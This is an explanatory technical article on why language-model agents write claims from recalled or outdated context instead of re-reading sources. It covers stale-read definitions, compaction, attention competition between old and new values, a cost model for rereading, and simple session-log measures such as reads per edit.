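# Why language models write from recall instead of re-reading their sources, and how to detect stale reads in long sessions

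## What an agent works from when it writes a claim

A language-model agent is a program that carries out a task by repeatedly calling a large language model and performing the actions the model requests, such as opening a file, running a command or searching the web. People use agents to write and repair software, and to draft reports and manuals from collections of documents. Each claim or edit should be based on its source, which here means the file, document or record it is about. In a long session, however, an agent may open a source once near the start, then write about it or edit it many times without reopening it. The agent is then writing from recall, using what a tool returned earlier, its own summaries and conclusions, or what the model learned in training.

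Recall is often good enough, and an agent that reopened every file before every sentence would be slow and expensive. But a wrong claim written from recall can look just like a correct one. Someone may have changed the source since the agent read it, or the model may reproduce an unchanged source incorrectly. Understanding how either error happens requires knowing what text the model has in its context when it writes.

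### How a session runs

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model as a function that takes one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns another. The input to a single call, known as the context, contains the standing instructions, tool descriptions, the user's messages, the results of earlier tool calls and the model's own earlier replies. A separate program, the harness, assembles that input, runs the tools and stores the session. Two widely used coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, each combine a harness with a model.

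According to *Prompt caching* in Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, the model retains nothing between requests, so the harness resends the full context each time. Bolin (2026) describes the cycle for Codex in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The harness sends the context, and the model returns either a final message for the user or a tool call. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the context and calls the model again. One user message can set off hundreds of these rounds.

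An observation is the text a tool returns at one moment. Tirmazi and colleagues describe a short Codex session in which a user asks for a fix to a type error in main.py. On the first call, the model requests the file's contents, and the harness appends them to the context. On the second, the model locates the fault on line 42 and requests a patch, which the harness applies before appending a confirmation. On the third, the model requests a test run, and the output is so long that the harness must shorten the context before continuing.

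The harness never updates an earlier observation during this cycle. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, call tool observations snapshots, which can become outdated when, for example, a second agent updates a file that the first has read, a developer revises a configuration by hand during the run, or another program alters a database record. According to Anthropic's documentation, when a user edits a source file that Claude Code has already read, the copy in the conversation does not change. The harness can append a notice that the file has changed, but the old text remains above it. Some of the agent's instructions can also become outdated. Claude Code reads the main project instruction file, CLAUDE.md, when the session starts and holds it in memory, so an edit takes effect only after the user restarts, clears or compacts the session.

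### How observations leave the context

Every model has a context window, which limits how many tokens it can process in one call. Tirmazi and colleagues report that the limit for Claude Fable 5 is 1,000,000 tokens. Harnesses usually intervene well before a session reaches the limit, and they have two main ways of doing so.

Compaction replaces the conversation history with a summary, usually written by a language model. In an example in Anthropic's *Context editing*, a history of nearly 100,000 tokens is reduced to between 2,000 and 3,000, and the agent continues as though the summary were the original conversation. Codex and Google's Gemini CLI rely on summarising alone, according to Tirmazi and colleagues, whereas Claude Code first tries lighter measures, such as compressing large tool outputs.

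The other way is to clear old tool results. Anthropic's version removes the oldest results first and leaves a placeholder for each. By default it starts once the input passes 100,000 tokens and keeps the three most recent tool uses. The tool calls stay visible, so the context may show that the agent opened a file but contain none of the file's text. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, an Anthropic engineering post from September 2025, recommends clearing as one of the safest ways to save space, and includes this rhetorical question about results deep in the history: "why would the agent need to see the raw result again?" An agent needs to see it again when it is about to make a precise claim about the file. It can reopen the file, but the harness doesn't require it to.

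Anthropic applies clearing on the server, just before the text reaches the model, and the client program keeps the unedited history. A person who later reads the stored log may therefore see the contents of a file at a point where the model had only the placeholder.

### "Cached" recall is not prompt caching

An agent working from an old observation can fairly be said to answer from a cached copy, where "cached" describes its behaviour. In Liu and colleagues' version of this comparison, the file is the authoritative version, the observation in the context is a cached copy, and agents mostly lack the machinery that computer hardware uses to mark such copies as invalid when the original changes.

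The model works from the same context with or without prompt caching, so turning caching off would raise the user's bill but not reduce the number of stale observations. When a model processes its input, it computes intermediate values, called key-value states, that let it refer back to earlier tokens. Most of each request repeats the one before, so the provider can save the values for the unchanged beginning and reuse them, which makes the call cheaper and faster. OpenAI states in its documentation that the cache stores these values, not the text, and that caching does not change how the model generates its output. Anthropic's *Prompt Caching (beta)* contains the same assurance.

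Prompt caching indirectly favours adding new text at the end of the context over correcting old text. Providers can reuse saved values only up to the first token that differs, so a harness that corrected a file's text far back in the conversation would pay to process everything after it again. Bolin reports that when the working directory or the permissions change during a session, Codex preserves the cache where possible by appending a new message instead of changing the earlier one.

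### Four things a claim can rest on

Suppose an agent writes that a configuration file sets a certain limit to 100. It could write the same sentence whether it opened the file a moment ago, is relying on an observation from two hours earlier, took the figure from a summary, or learned in training that 100 is the usual default.

A fresh read is the best of these, but it supports claims only about the text it returned. Agents often read a range of lines or search for a term and see only the matching lines, which isn't enough evidence for a claim about the whole file. The file can also change between the read and the claim when several agents or people are working in the same folder, though that interval is short and the risk is presumably small in most sessions.

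An older observation may still be in the context word for word, but its source may have changed since the model read it. Even if the source has not changed, the model may fail to reproduce the text correctly, because it has to pick the right passage out of everything that has accumulated since. Anthropic's engineering post describes "context rot", in which a model recalls information from its context less accurately as the number of tokens grows. Anthropic says that this happens in all models, though more gently in some, and that the decline is gradual, with no sharp threshold. It attributes the effect partly to the way the model relates every token to every other, which makes *n*² pairs for *n* tokens. As *n* grows, the model captures these relationships less well. Tirmazi and colleagues also cite earlier research in which accuracy fell when the relevant passage was in the middle of a long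 context.

Summaries and notes add a further step between the source and the claim. They include the output of compaction, the notes an agent keeps in a file, its plans, and the reports of subagents, which are helper agents that may process tens of thousands of tokens and return one or two thousand. A summary can be wrong from the start. In *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, Soldani (2026) describes two cases from preparing his own book. An automated pass that summarised product documentation listed three real features as non-existent, and a second pass attributed an international security guideline to a single agency, when two national agencies had issued it jointly with seventeen foreign partners. Soldani caught both errors because he checked every claim against the original page, and he discards the summary wherever the two disagree.

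An accurate summary can also go out of date, and it usually carries less information about its age than an observation does. The sample summary in Anthropic's documentation contains the line "Test coverage at 67%". That may have been true when the agent measured it, but it is probably false after three new tests, and the line doesn't record which version of the code was measured or which command was used. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Concord, their proposed system for repairing outdated observations, does not revise the summaries, plans or decisions that an agent has already derived from those observations.

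Training knowledge is what the model can state with no source in the context. It is nearly useless for the details of a user's own project because, as Tirmazi and colleagues point out, the model never saw the current codebase, the edited files or the tool outputs in training. The model is more likely to rely on training knowledge when a source is public, because it may well have learned an earlier version. Such knowledge can age quickly. Soldani first checked his book against the Claude Code documentation on 23 August 2026. By 12 November the documentation's index had 203 pages, of which 41 were new, and 29 of the old ones had gone. A model that described the product from training could give a fluent, specific account that was several versions out of date.

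### The definition of a stale read

Only one of these faults is a stale read in the strict sense, and Liu and colleagues define it formally. They treat a session as a sequence of steps. Before step *t* the context consists of the prompt *p* followed by every earlier action and the observation it returned:

Cₜ = (p, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

If the action at step *i* reads a source R, then the observation oᵢ is whatever reading R returned at that step, written readᵢ(R). At a later step *j* the observation is stale under two conditions:

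stale(oᵢ, j) ⇔ oᵢ ∈ Cⱼ and oᵢ ≠ readⱼ(R)

An observation is stale when it is still in the context but differs from what reading the same source would return now. A stale-observation failure occurs only when the agent treats the old observation as current evidence and produces something that conflicts with the present state of the source.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a staged example in which an agent maintains the code for a small online shop. An order ships free if its total is at least the threshold set in a configuration file. The agent reads the file, which sets the threshold to 100, and the harness adds that text to the context. Somebody then lowers the threshold to 50 without the agent seeing the change. When asked whether an order of 60 ships free, the agent compares 60 with 100 and answers no, although the order now qualifies. The example shows that this failure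 can happen, but not how often it does.

The stale read produces a wrong answer only for orders from 50 up to just under 100. The agent would have said yes to an order for 120 and no to an order for 40, and both answers would have been correct under either the old or the new threshold. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the agent had current information, and a reviewer who spot-checks a few outputs can easily miss an observation that has been stale for hours.

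Under this definition, age alone does not make an observation stale. If nobody has changed the file, a read from the first minute of a ten-hour session is still accurate. If somebody changes the file and then restores it, the old observation becomes accurate again. Because an observation is compared with what the same read would return now, a change near the end of a long file does not make an observation of its first fifty lines stale. An observation also stops being stale when the harness clears it, since it is no longer in the context, but a conclusion the agent drew from it may remain in a later message.

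The definition also covers the agent's own edits, so a read can become stale even if no other person or program changes the file. In the Codex session described above, the context after the second step contains main.py as it was before the patch and a confirmation that the patch was applied. Strictly, the first observation is now stale, and the model has to combine the old text with the change it requested to know what the file contains. This is easy enough for one corrected line, but much harder after thirty patches and a run of an automatic formatter.

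### A changed source and a misremembered one

Now suppose that nobody edited the shop's configuration. The agent correctly read the threshold as 100, but late in a long session the model writes that it is 50, perhaps because another setting in the same project has that value. The finished text contradicts the file, as it would if the agent had relied on a stale read, but no observation in the context is stale.

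Determining whether a claim is out of date or misstates what the model read requires three texts: the claim, the observation recorded in the log, and the current source. If the claim matches the observation but the source no longer matches either, the source changed. If the observation and the source still match but the claim differs from them, the model misremembered or relied on a summary that was already wrong. In mixed cases, the source has changed and the claim matches neither version.

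Tirmazi and colleagues give a clear example of information being lost even though its source had not changed. They placed a list of 15,000 items in a context, had Anthropic's compaction service condense it, and then asked whether particular items had been on the list. The error rate was close to that of random guessing, and they used a control experiment to trace the errors to information lost in compaction. Soldani's three missing features are another example, since the documentation pages had described them all along.

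Which safeguards work depends on whether the file has changed since the model read it or the model has got its contents wrong. A harness can detect a changed file by comparing its timestamp, or a fingerprint of its contents, with the one stored at the last read. This comparison can't catch a model's mistake about an unchanged file. Rereading the source gives the model the right text in both cases.

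## Why a model answers from recall instead of reading again

An agent nearly always has a tool for reading its source again, so when it writes a false claim from recall, we need to know both why it didn't reread the source and why the text it already had misled it. Researchers have studied misleading contexts far more than the decision not to reread, so explanations of that decision are based more on argument than on experiment.

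### An unseen change leaves no trace in the context

A language model computes the probabilities of its next words from the context alone. Suppose an agent works in two copies of the online shop and reads a free-shipping threshold of 100 in both. Somebody then lowers the threshold to 50 in one copy, but the agent doesn't see the change. The two contexts are still identical, so the model is equally likely to refuse free shipping on an order of 60 in both shops, although refusing is now wrong in one of them. Better memory or more careful reasoning would not help it tell the shops apart.

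The model can still estimate how likely a file is to have changed from the kind of file, the number of people working on it and the time since the read, and it can ask for a new read when a change is likely. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do this. The researchers built 1,864 conversations in which an agent looks something up with a tool and the user later asks a question that the earlier result could answer. The subjects ranged from published specifications, which hardly change, to stock prices. The researchers wrote three versions of each conversation, with different amounts of time before the last question, and human annotators judged whether the agent should call the tool again or answer from what it had. In 3,016 cases the annotators clearly favoured one or the other.

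Cheng and colleagues then scored 18 models on those cases. A model's score is the average of two rates: how often it called the tool when the annotators wanted a call, and how often it refrained when they did not. Choosing at random gives 50%. Without timestamps, the best model scored slightly above 55%. With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65%. The timestamps made most models call tools more often whether or not the annotators wanted a call, which suggests that the models became generally more cautious without weighing the elapsed time. Reasoning models seldom mentioned the elapsed time, and fewer than 4% of the Qwen3 models' reasoning traces mentioned a timestamp.

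The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, and the standard was human preference, not whether the old answer had become wrong. Liu and colleagues, the developers of Concord, tested newer models on files. They altered a fact in a set of documents, let the agent read the altered sentence, and restored the original as soon as the harness had recorded the read. The agent could search and open files again before answering, but it received no notice of the change. Claude Sonnet 5 answered 20 of 40 questions correctly, GLM 5.2 answered 15 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 24. All three answered all 40 correctly when the documents did not change. The results show that capable models of 2026 don't routinely check a source again before they rely on it, but they don't measure how often stale reads cause errors in ordinary work, because the researchers timed every change to cause errors.

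An outdated line can also influence an agent without appearing in anything it writes. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) reports experiments in which Claude Code worked in projects whose instruction file still gave an old location for some of the code. Agents used an outdated path in 133 runs. They had mentioned the instruction file beforehand in only 2 of those runs and opened it in none, since the harness had already loaded its text. When a bug report or a failing test pointed to the right file, no agent went to the old location.

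However, an agent can have both outdated and current information in its context, notice that they disagree, and still act on the outdated information. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) describes a project whose instruction file asks for print statements although the existing code uses logging. The agent opened the code, reported the conflict, and wrote print statements anyway. It may have given the instruction file more authority because instruction files reach the model as instructions, whereas the contents of source files reach it as tool output. The agent used logging when a sentence in the user's own settings told it to follow the code if the two disagreed.

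### Old and new versions compete when the model copies

To write a value that appears earlier in the context, a model has to copy it from the right place, which it does with attention. For each new token, many components called attention heads each assign a weight to every earlier token and pass on information mainly from the tokens they weight most.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, identified the attention heads that copy text from the context. They hid a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park, San Francisco, in up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked the model about it. For each head, they counted how often the token with the most attention weight was the one the model was writing. Only about 3 to 6% of the heads copied at least a tenth of the hidden sentence in this way. When the researchers switched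 off the strongest of these "retrieval heads", the model recommended going to the beach instead. Switching off other heads at random harmed the model's answers much less.

The answer about the beach is fluent and fits the question, so a reader without the source would see nothing wrong with it. Models sometimes failed in the same way with every head working, because the retrieval heads attended to the wrong passage or to the very first token of the input, which carries little information. Wu and colleagues studied small models that are now old, but *DySCO* (2026) still uses retrieval heads to explain how models look up and copy text from a long context.

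The weights of a head add up to one, so other passages can take weight away from the right one. If the head gives the current value a score *s* and each of the other tokens a score *sⱼ*, the share of weight left for the current value is

a = eˢ / (eˢ + Σⱼ eˢʲ)

Suppose the current value scores one point higher than any old version, and everything else in the context scores too low to matter. With one old version present, the current value receives 2.72 / (2.72 + 1), or 73% of the weight. With four old versions, it receives 2.72 / (2.72 + 4), or 40%, although its score has not changed. Xie (2026) points out in *Learning to Forget* that standard attention has no mechanism for shutting out an entry that a later one has replaced.

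Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, tested the effect by repeatedly assigning new values to one variable and asking for the latest value. Of 333 wrong answers from the small model Qwen2.5-7B, 331 were old values of the same variable. GPT-4o and several models with about 70 billion parameters made such errors after 64 reassignments but answered every prompt of the same length correctly when it contained no reassignments, so length was not the cause. On this simple task, the newer models GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 questions correctly after 256 reassignments.

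Models do much worse when each update depends on earlier ones. Guo and colleagues wrote warehouse and software-release logs of 2,048 operations and asked models about the final state. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, with nine more of its responses cut off at the output limit. Both answered all 40 correctly when given the final state directly. Part of the difficulty is working through a long chain of changes. An agent that has patched a file thirty times and relies on its record of the patches has a similar task, but re-reading the file would give it the final state.

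Guo and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on two of the smaller models to identify the current value from the model's internal state as it answered. When Qwen2.5-7B gave an old value, the probe still assigned the current one an average probability of 84.8%. For Llama-3.1-8B the figure was 82.2%, and shuffling the labels reduced it to between 3 and 7%. The models therefore still held the current value internally when they gave an old one. When the researchers manually shifted attention towards the current value, Llama's accuracy rose from 42% to 89%. This shows that attention is a cause of these errors, at least in models whose internals researchers can alter.

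Other experiments also found this competition between values, but their results differ on which old value wins. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) found that after a few updates, models made errors close to the latest value. With more updates, the errors shifted to much older values and eventually to values that had never appeared in the text. Chattaraj and Raj (2026) tested 39 models in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, and in all of them earlier values disturbed the recall of later ones more than the reverse. More than 97% of the wrong answers in their experiments gave no sign of uncertainty. Programs that store facts for an agent between conversations have the same problem. In one case from *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a user had moved from Seattle to Austin. When a question assumed the old address, the program ranked the Seattle memory first and the best Austin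 memory tenth, and the agent gave advice about Seattle.

All these experiments put the new value somewhere in the model's input, so they explain errors about a file that the agent has edited or reread, but not errors about a change it never saw.

### How much length matters

Context rot, the weakening of recall in long inputs, affects even simple tasks. In Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), 18 models, including some of the most capable at the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, became less reliable as the input grew. Longer inputs also usually contain more passages that resemble the one the model needs, and researchers disagree about whether the length or the similar passages cause the decline.

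Du and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to isolate the effect of length by hiding the added tokens from the model's attention, so they couldn't compete with the relevant text. That text stayed as far from the question as before, and accuracy still fell by at least 7.9% at 30,000 tokens. Yinuo Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, argues that the hiding itself causes much of this loss, because it leaves long gaps of a kind that didn't occur in training. On a task of finding one secret code, a small Qwen model's accuracy fell by 46 percentage points when 32,000 tokens of filler were hidden, but didn't fall when the same filler was left visible.

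Yinuo Liu then replaced the neutral filler with sentences in the same form as the one containing the code. At 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 11 and 21%. Most of the drop came from sentences that gave a different code for the same item. In shorter contexts, five models scored 97 to 100% without such a contradiction and 25 to 52% with at least one. The share of attention on the right sentence predicted the drop in accuracy far better than context length did.

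These results come from models of at most 3 billion parameters and a single artificial task, and Yinuo Liu did not intervene on attention, so they show a strong association but don't establish a cause. Length alone did lower accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, where padding the prompt with blank space to 4,096 tokens reduced the same Qwen model's score from 59% to 36%. Contradictory passages seem to cause most of the errors when a model has to find and copy something, and length can cause additional errors when it has to reason.

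Large recent models cope much better with length. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports a test that padded a set of puzzles with unrelated ones, from about 99,000 tokens to about 790,000. GPT-5.5's accuracy went from 44.2% to 42.0%, a difference small enough to be chance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test in which the model has to find the right one among eight similar passages. At 512,000 to 1 million tokens, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%, against 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Willison (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, thinks OpenAI may have overcome one of the long-standing problems with long contexts. The scores are OpenAI's own, and the test measures whether a model can find a passage, not whether the passage is still true. If copying becomes nearly perfect, misremembered sources should become rarer, but stale reads will remain as common.

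### Earlier statements by the model reinforce the old value

The agent's own writing also becomes part of its context. Suppose the shop agent has written in a plan, a code comment and a message to the user that customers pay for shipping on orders under 100. The context now contains the old threshold four times, and the agent's three copies are more recent than the original observation.

Guo and colleagues' experiments suggest that repeating an old value makes a model more likely to return it. In dialogues about a user's preferences, Qwen2.5-7B returned an old value in 75.5 to 94.5% of cases when that value came up again near the question. The rate was 16% when another variable appeared near the question and nothing repeated the old value. Wording explains some of the difference, because a repeated preference can look like a renewed one. Labelling the repetition as history cut the rate to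 25.5%. In a separate test of position, which used identical messages, moving such a historical mention closer to the question raised Qwen's rate from 14.8% to 36.7%, though GPT-4o never returned an old value in either arrangement. The researchers supplied the old values in these dialogues, so applying the result to conclusions that an agent has written itself is an inference, though a fairly natural one.

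Research on conversations offers broader but less direct support. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) compared how models performed when the user stated a whole task at once and when the details emerged over several messages. Across six kinds of task, the 15 models scored 39% lower on average in the longer conversations. Most of the decline came from reduced reliability, with the same model doing well on some attempts and badly on others. Laban and Hayashi conclude that a model that takes a wrong turn early in a conversation does not recover.

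Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute that diagnosis in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They attribute the decline to models misunderstanding what users mean, and their method for reducing these misunderstandings recovered much of the lost performance. If they are right, the 39% decline mostly measures how models handle incomplete requests, and an agent given a full specification at the start should lose less performance.

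Neither account shows how strongly an agent's own false statement affects its later answers. In traces from the Concord experiment, agents repeated an answer after the researchers had restored the source. They may have repeated it because of their earlier conclusion or because the altered sentence was still in the context. To find out which, someone would have to delete only the agent's conclusion, leave the altered sentence in place, and see whether the answer changed.

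### Training knowledge can displace the source

A source can also contradict what the model learned in training. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) calls this a context-memory conflict. For example, a project may set a timeout to 5 seconds when the default in the library's public documentation is 30. An agent may read the project's value and, hours later, write the default instead.

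*Task Matters* (2025) found that every model it tested did worse when the required answer contradicted the model's training knowledge, except on tasks that required no knowledge. Copying one number out of a file may fall under that exception, but explaining what the number means or how the whole program behaves probably does not. *FaithfulRAG* (2025) summarises earlier work in which models tended to ignore text that contradicted their training knowledge, and relied on that knowledge even when given evidence on both sides.

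The Concord experiment shows that newer models often do the opposite. Its questions come from HotpotQA, a public dataset built on Wikipedia, so the models had probably seen many of the original facts in training. Many of the wrong answers still matched the altered sentence, which means the models used the text in the context over what they had learned in training. Some of the correct answers may have come from training knowledge, in which case the models avoided the stale read only by ignoring what they had read.

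A model may rely most on its training knowledge when it has nothing better to copy. When Wu and colleagues switched off the retrieval heads of a small Mistral model, its performance hardly changed on questions it answered directly from training. A model that can't find a passage in its context can therefore still produce a plausible answer. The same could happen after a harness clears an old tool result. Nobody appears to have measured how often agents answer from training in that situation, so extending the question-answering experiments to coding sessions is conjecture.

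### Reading is an action the model has to choose

These faults would rarely cause an error if the agent opened the source just before each claim. To do that, the model has to generate a tool call when it could instead write the next sentence, and in most harnesses only the model decides which to do. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) examined such choices for factual questions with a web-search tool. Having the tool helped on average, but the models were far from using it where it would have helped most.

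Models seem to have information about whether they need a tool but don't act on it, as with the old values in Guo and colleagues' experiments. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) introduces a benchmark with 2,700 test tasks, some of which a model can solve alone and some of which require a tool. Before the model had written anything, a linear probe could detect from its internal state whether it needed the tool. Using the probe's output to steer the model removed 38% of its tool calls and lowered accuracy by 1.7%, while the best alternative with similar accuracy removed only 4.2%. However, this kind of probe can't detect that somebody has edited a file, because an unseen edit doesn't affect the model's internal state.

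Models also differ in how readily they call tools. When Cheng and colleagues gave models identical conversations without timestamps, Ministral-8B and Llama-3.2-3B called a tool nearly every time, while models from OpenAI and the Qwen family mostly answered directly. Training presumably accounts for much of that difference. After the researchers trained several small open models on examples of preferred and rejected choices, the models agreed with the annotators far more often on scenarios they had not seen, but a general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect.

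Ordinary training could teach a model not to reread. Suppose a company gives a coding agent 1 point for a working solution and deducts 0.01 for each extra read, to discourage waste. During training nobody else edits the files, and a second read saves the solution in perhaps 1 task out of 500. A second read therefore gains the agent 0.002 points on average, less than the 0.01 deducted, so training discourages it. Later the agent works in a shared repository, where a second read would save 1 task in 20 and gain 0.05 points on average, but it has already learned to skip that read. These numbers are invented, and developers publish too little about their rewards for an outsider to tell whether anything like this occurs.

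Many products also let the user set how much a model reasons before it responds, usually through a setting called effort. There is little evidence that lower effort reduces rereading, though one would expect it to, since a model that reasons less has fewer chances to notice that its recall might be wrong. *CL-bench* (2026) tested how well models solve tasks from material supplied in the context, and higher effort helped more models use that material when it was long. In Cheng and colleagues' study, turning on reasoning in the Qwen3 models made little or no difference to how well they chose between making a new tool call and using the old result. More effort may therefore make recall more accurate without making the agent reread more often.

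### When another read is worth its cost

Skipping a read is often the right decision. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) counts a tool call as unnecessary if the model already knows the answer or the call brings no new information. Rereading an unchanged file that the model remembers correctly meets that description. It also takes time and fills the context, and a fuller context doesn't reliably improve the work. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a benchmark for agents that run a chemistry simulator, compared a smaller and a larger allowance for raw simulator output in the context. With the larger allowance, GPT-5.4 used about 410,000 input tokens per question instead of 155,000, and its accuracy on 37 questions fell from 64.9% to 59.5%, while GPT-5.1's accuracy rose by eight points.

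A less obvious drawback of rereading is that, if the file has changed, the context then contains two contradictory versions. This condition produced errors in experiments by Guo and colleagues and by Yinuo Liu, but it is still much better than having only the outdated version.

*To Call or Not to Call* proposes that a model should call a tool only when the expected benefit is positive. For rereading, the rule becomes

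read again if p × L > c

where *p* is the probability that the recalled text is wrong and a fresh read would correct it, *L* is the cost of the resulting error, and *c* is the cost of the read.

Reading a file costs more than the price of the file's own tokens. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, with separate rates for cached text. Suppose cached input costs a tenth of the standard price, and an agent with 100,000 tokens already in context reads a 5,000-token file, then makes 40 more model calls in the session. The tool call itself, at about 100 output tokens, costs half a cent. Processing the existing context again for the extra request costs 10 cents. Processing the file for the first time costs 5 cents, and including it in the next 40 calls costs another 20. The total is about 36 cents.

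If finding and repairing a wrong edit would take $20 of a developer's time, the agent should read again whenever *p* is above 0.355 / 20, or about 1.8%. To estimate *p*, suppose somebody changes the file at random moments, once every ten hours on average. The probability that it has changed *t* hours after the last read is then 1 − e^(−t/10). Suppose also that a quarter of the changes affect the relevant lines, and that the model misremembers an unchanged file 1% of the time.

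| Time since the last read | File has changed | Recall is wrong (*p*) | Expected loss (*p* × $20) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1.7% | 1.4% | $0.28 | Write from recall |
| 2 hours | 18% | 5.5% | $1.10 | Read again |

With these figures, rereading becomes worthwhile after about 19 minutes. Without caching, the same read would cost $3.06 and would not become worthwhile for more than eight hours. The cost of an error matters even more than the price of the read. For a throwaway draft in which an error costs $1, rereading would never be worthwhile, since *p* can't rise above 26% under these assumptions. For a figure in a published manual, where an error might cost $500, the threshold is 0.07%, so the 1% risk of misremembering is enough to justify a read even if nobody has changed the file.

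The 1% is the least well-supported number in this calculation, because nobody seems to have measured how often agents misremember unchanged files in real sessions. How often a file changes is easier to find, since the project's version history records it. An agent can also cut the cost of a read to about 3 cents by requesting only the 500 tokens it needs, together with another tool call it was going to make anyway. The threshold for the $20 edit is then 0.15%, and rereading is worth the cost even if the last read was a minute ago.

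## Finding long stretches of writing without reading in a session log

A harness normally logs every tool call in a session, so anyone who suspects that an agent is writing from recall can check how long ago it opened each source. Counting reads and writes takes little effort, doesn't require judging the text, and shows which parts of a ten-hour session deserve a closer look, though it can't prove that a claim is wrong.

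### Four measures

A script first sorts the tool calls into reads, writes and everything else. It can then compute four measures:

- Reads per edit is the number of reads divided by the number of edits.
- The share of unread edits is the proportion of edits that went into files the agent had not read beforehand in the session.
- The longest run is the largest number of writes in a row with no read between them.
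- The count per source is the number of writes since the agent last read that source.

To count the writes since each source was last read, the script goes through the log in order and keeps one counter per source. Reading a source sets its counter to zero, and every write adds one to all the counters. Another counter also goes up with each write but resets when any source is read, so it gives the length of the current run of writes.

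The script also has to recognise the same file under different names, because an agent may open it once by its full path and once by a shorter one. *SWE-Trail* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, normalises file names for this reason. It counts every read of a file after the first as a repeated read, even if the agent has edited the file in between. It then divides the repeated reads by all file reads, which gives zero for an agent that never rereads a file.

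A script is better suited to this counting than a language model. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compared a search program called ProcGrep with six language models on questions about agent logs, such as how many files an agent read or whether it skipped a certain step. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached an F1 score of 0.278, where 1 means no missed or false matches. It took 1.7 seconds per decision, while ProcGrep took about a millionth of a second. ProcGrep's perfect score means little because Oderinwale used its exact matches as the correct answers, but the models scored too low to be relied on to count their own reads.

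### A worked log

Suppose an agent is writing a report from three documents, A, B and C. It reads all three and writes two passages. A user then edits B without telling the agent. The agent writes three more passages, reads C again and writes a sixth.

| Event | Current run of writes | Writes since A was read | Writes since B was read | Writes since C was read | Writes since B changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
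| Read A | 0 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Read B | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Read C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Write 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Write 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | – |
| User edits B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Write 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Write 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Write 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Read C | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Write 6 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4 |

The log has 4 reads and 6 writes, or 0.67 reads per write, and its longest run of writes without a read is 5. By the end, the agent has written 6 passages since it last read B, 4 of them after B changed.

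The overall ratio does not show this. If the agent had reopened B instead of C before the sixth passage, the log would still have 4 reads, 6 writes and a longest run of 5, but the agent would have seen the new version of B. If it had reread C before every passage from the second onwards, the log would have 8 reads, the ratio would double to 1.33 and the longest run would shrink to 1. The agent would look much more careful but would still have written four passages from an outdated B.

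The count per source shows that the agent hasn't opened A or B for six writes, but it doesn't distinguish B, which the user has edited, from A, which nobody has changed. The reviewer also needs to know when each source changed. The log may not include this because the user edited B outside the session, but the file's timestamp gives the latest change and a version history gives the earlier ones. Ranking the sources by writes since they changed puts B first with four, while A and C have none. The reviewer can then read passages 3 to 6 to see which use anything from B.

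The share of unread edits isn't very useful for this log. The agent writes into its own report, which it never opens, so every write is unread under a strict count, and none are if the count excludes the agent's own text. The measure suits coding agents better because a coding agent's edit usually has to fit the file it changes.

### False alarms and misses

New files cause the most obvious false alarms. An agent that creates a file has no earlier version to read, so the script should ignore the first write. It should usually also ignore a second edit to text the agent has just written, since that text is still in the context word for word. If a formatter or a colleague has changed the file since, the script should count the edit.

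A script that counts only calls to the dedicated read tool will miss other ways an agent can get a file's contents. Agents often print a file with a shell command such as `cat` or `sed`, or find the lines they need in search results. A subagent may have read the file and reported back, in which case the main agent's log contains the edit without the read. The harness may also have loaded the file itself, as Claude Code does with a project's main instruction file.

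The ratio also depends on how an agent divides its work. An agent that reads three files and makes one large edit scores 3.0. If it makes the same change in six small edits, it scores 0.5, though it has read just as much.

The opposite error, missing a session that has a problem, is worse because nobody investigates a session that looks healthy. An agent can read many files but never open the one that matters, or read the first fifty lines of a file and then edit line 400. The log also still shows a read after the harness has cleared or summarised its text, so a script that can detect these events should mark the source as unavailable from that point. None of the four measures can detect when a model misremembers what it read, and an agent that reads more won't necessarily recover after somebody changes its files.

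### Reads per edit in one engineer's Claude Code logs

The best-known use of these measures is a complaint about Claude Code. VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* reports that Stella Laurenzo filed an issue titled "Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates" on the product's public GitHub page on 2 April 2026. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* identifies her as AMD's senior director of AI. The issue, number 42796, drew more than 2,200 reactions, and most accounts attribute its analysis to her.

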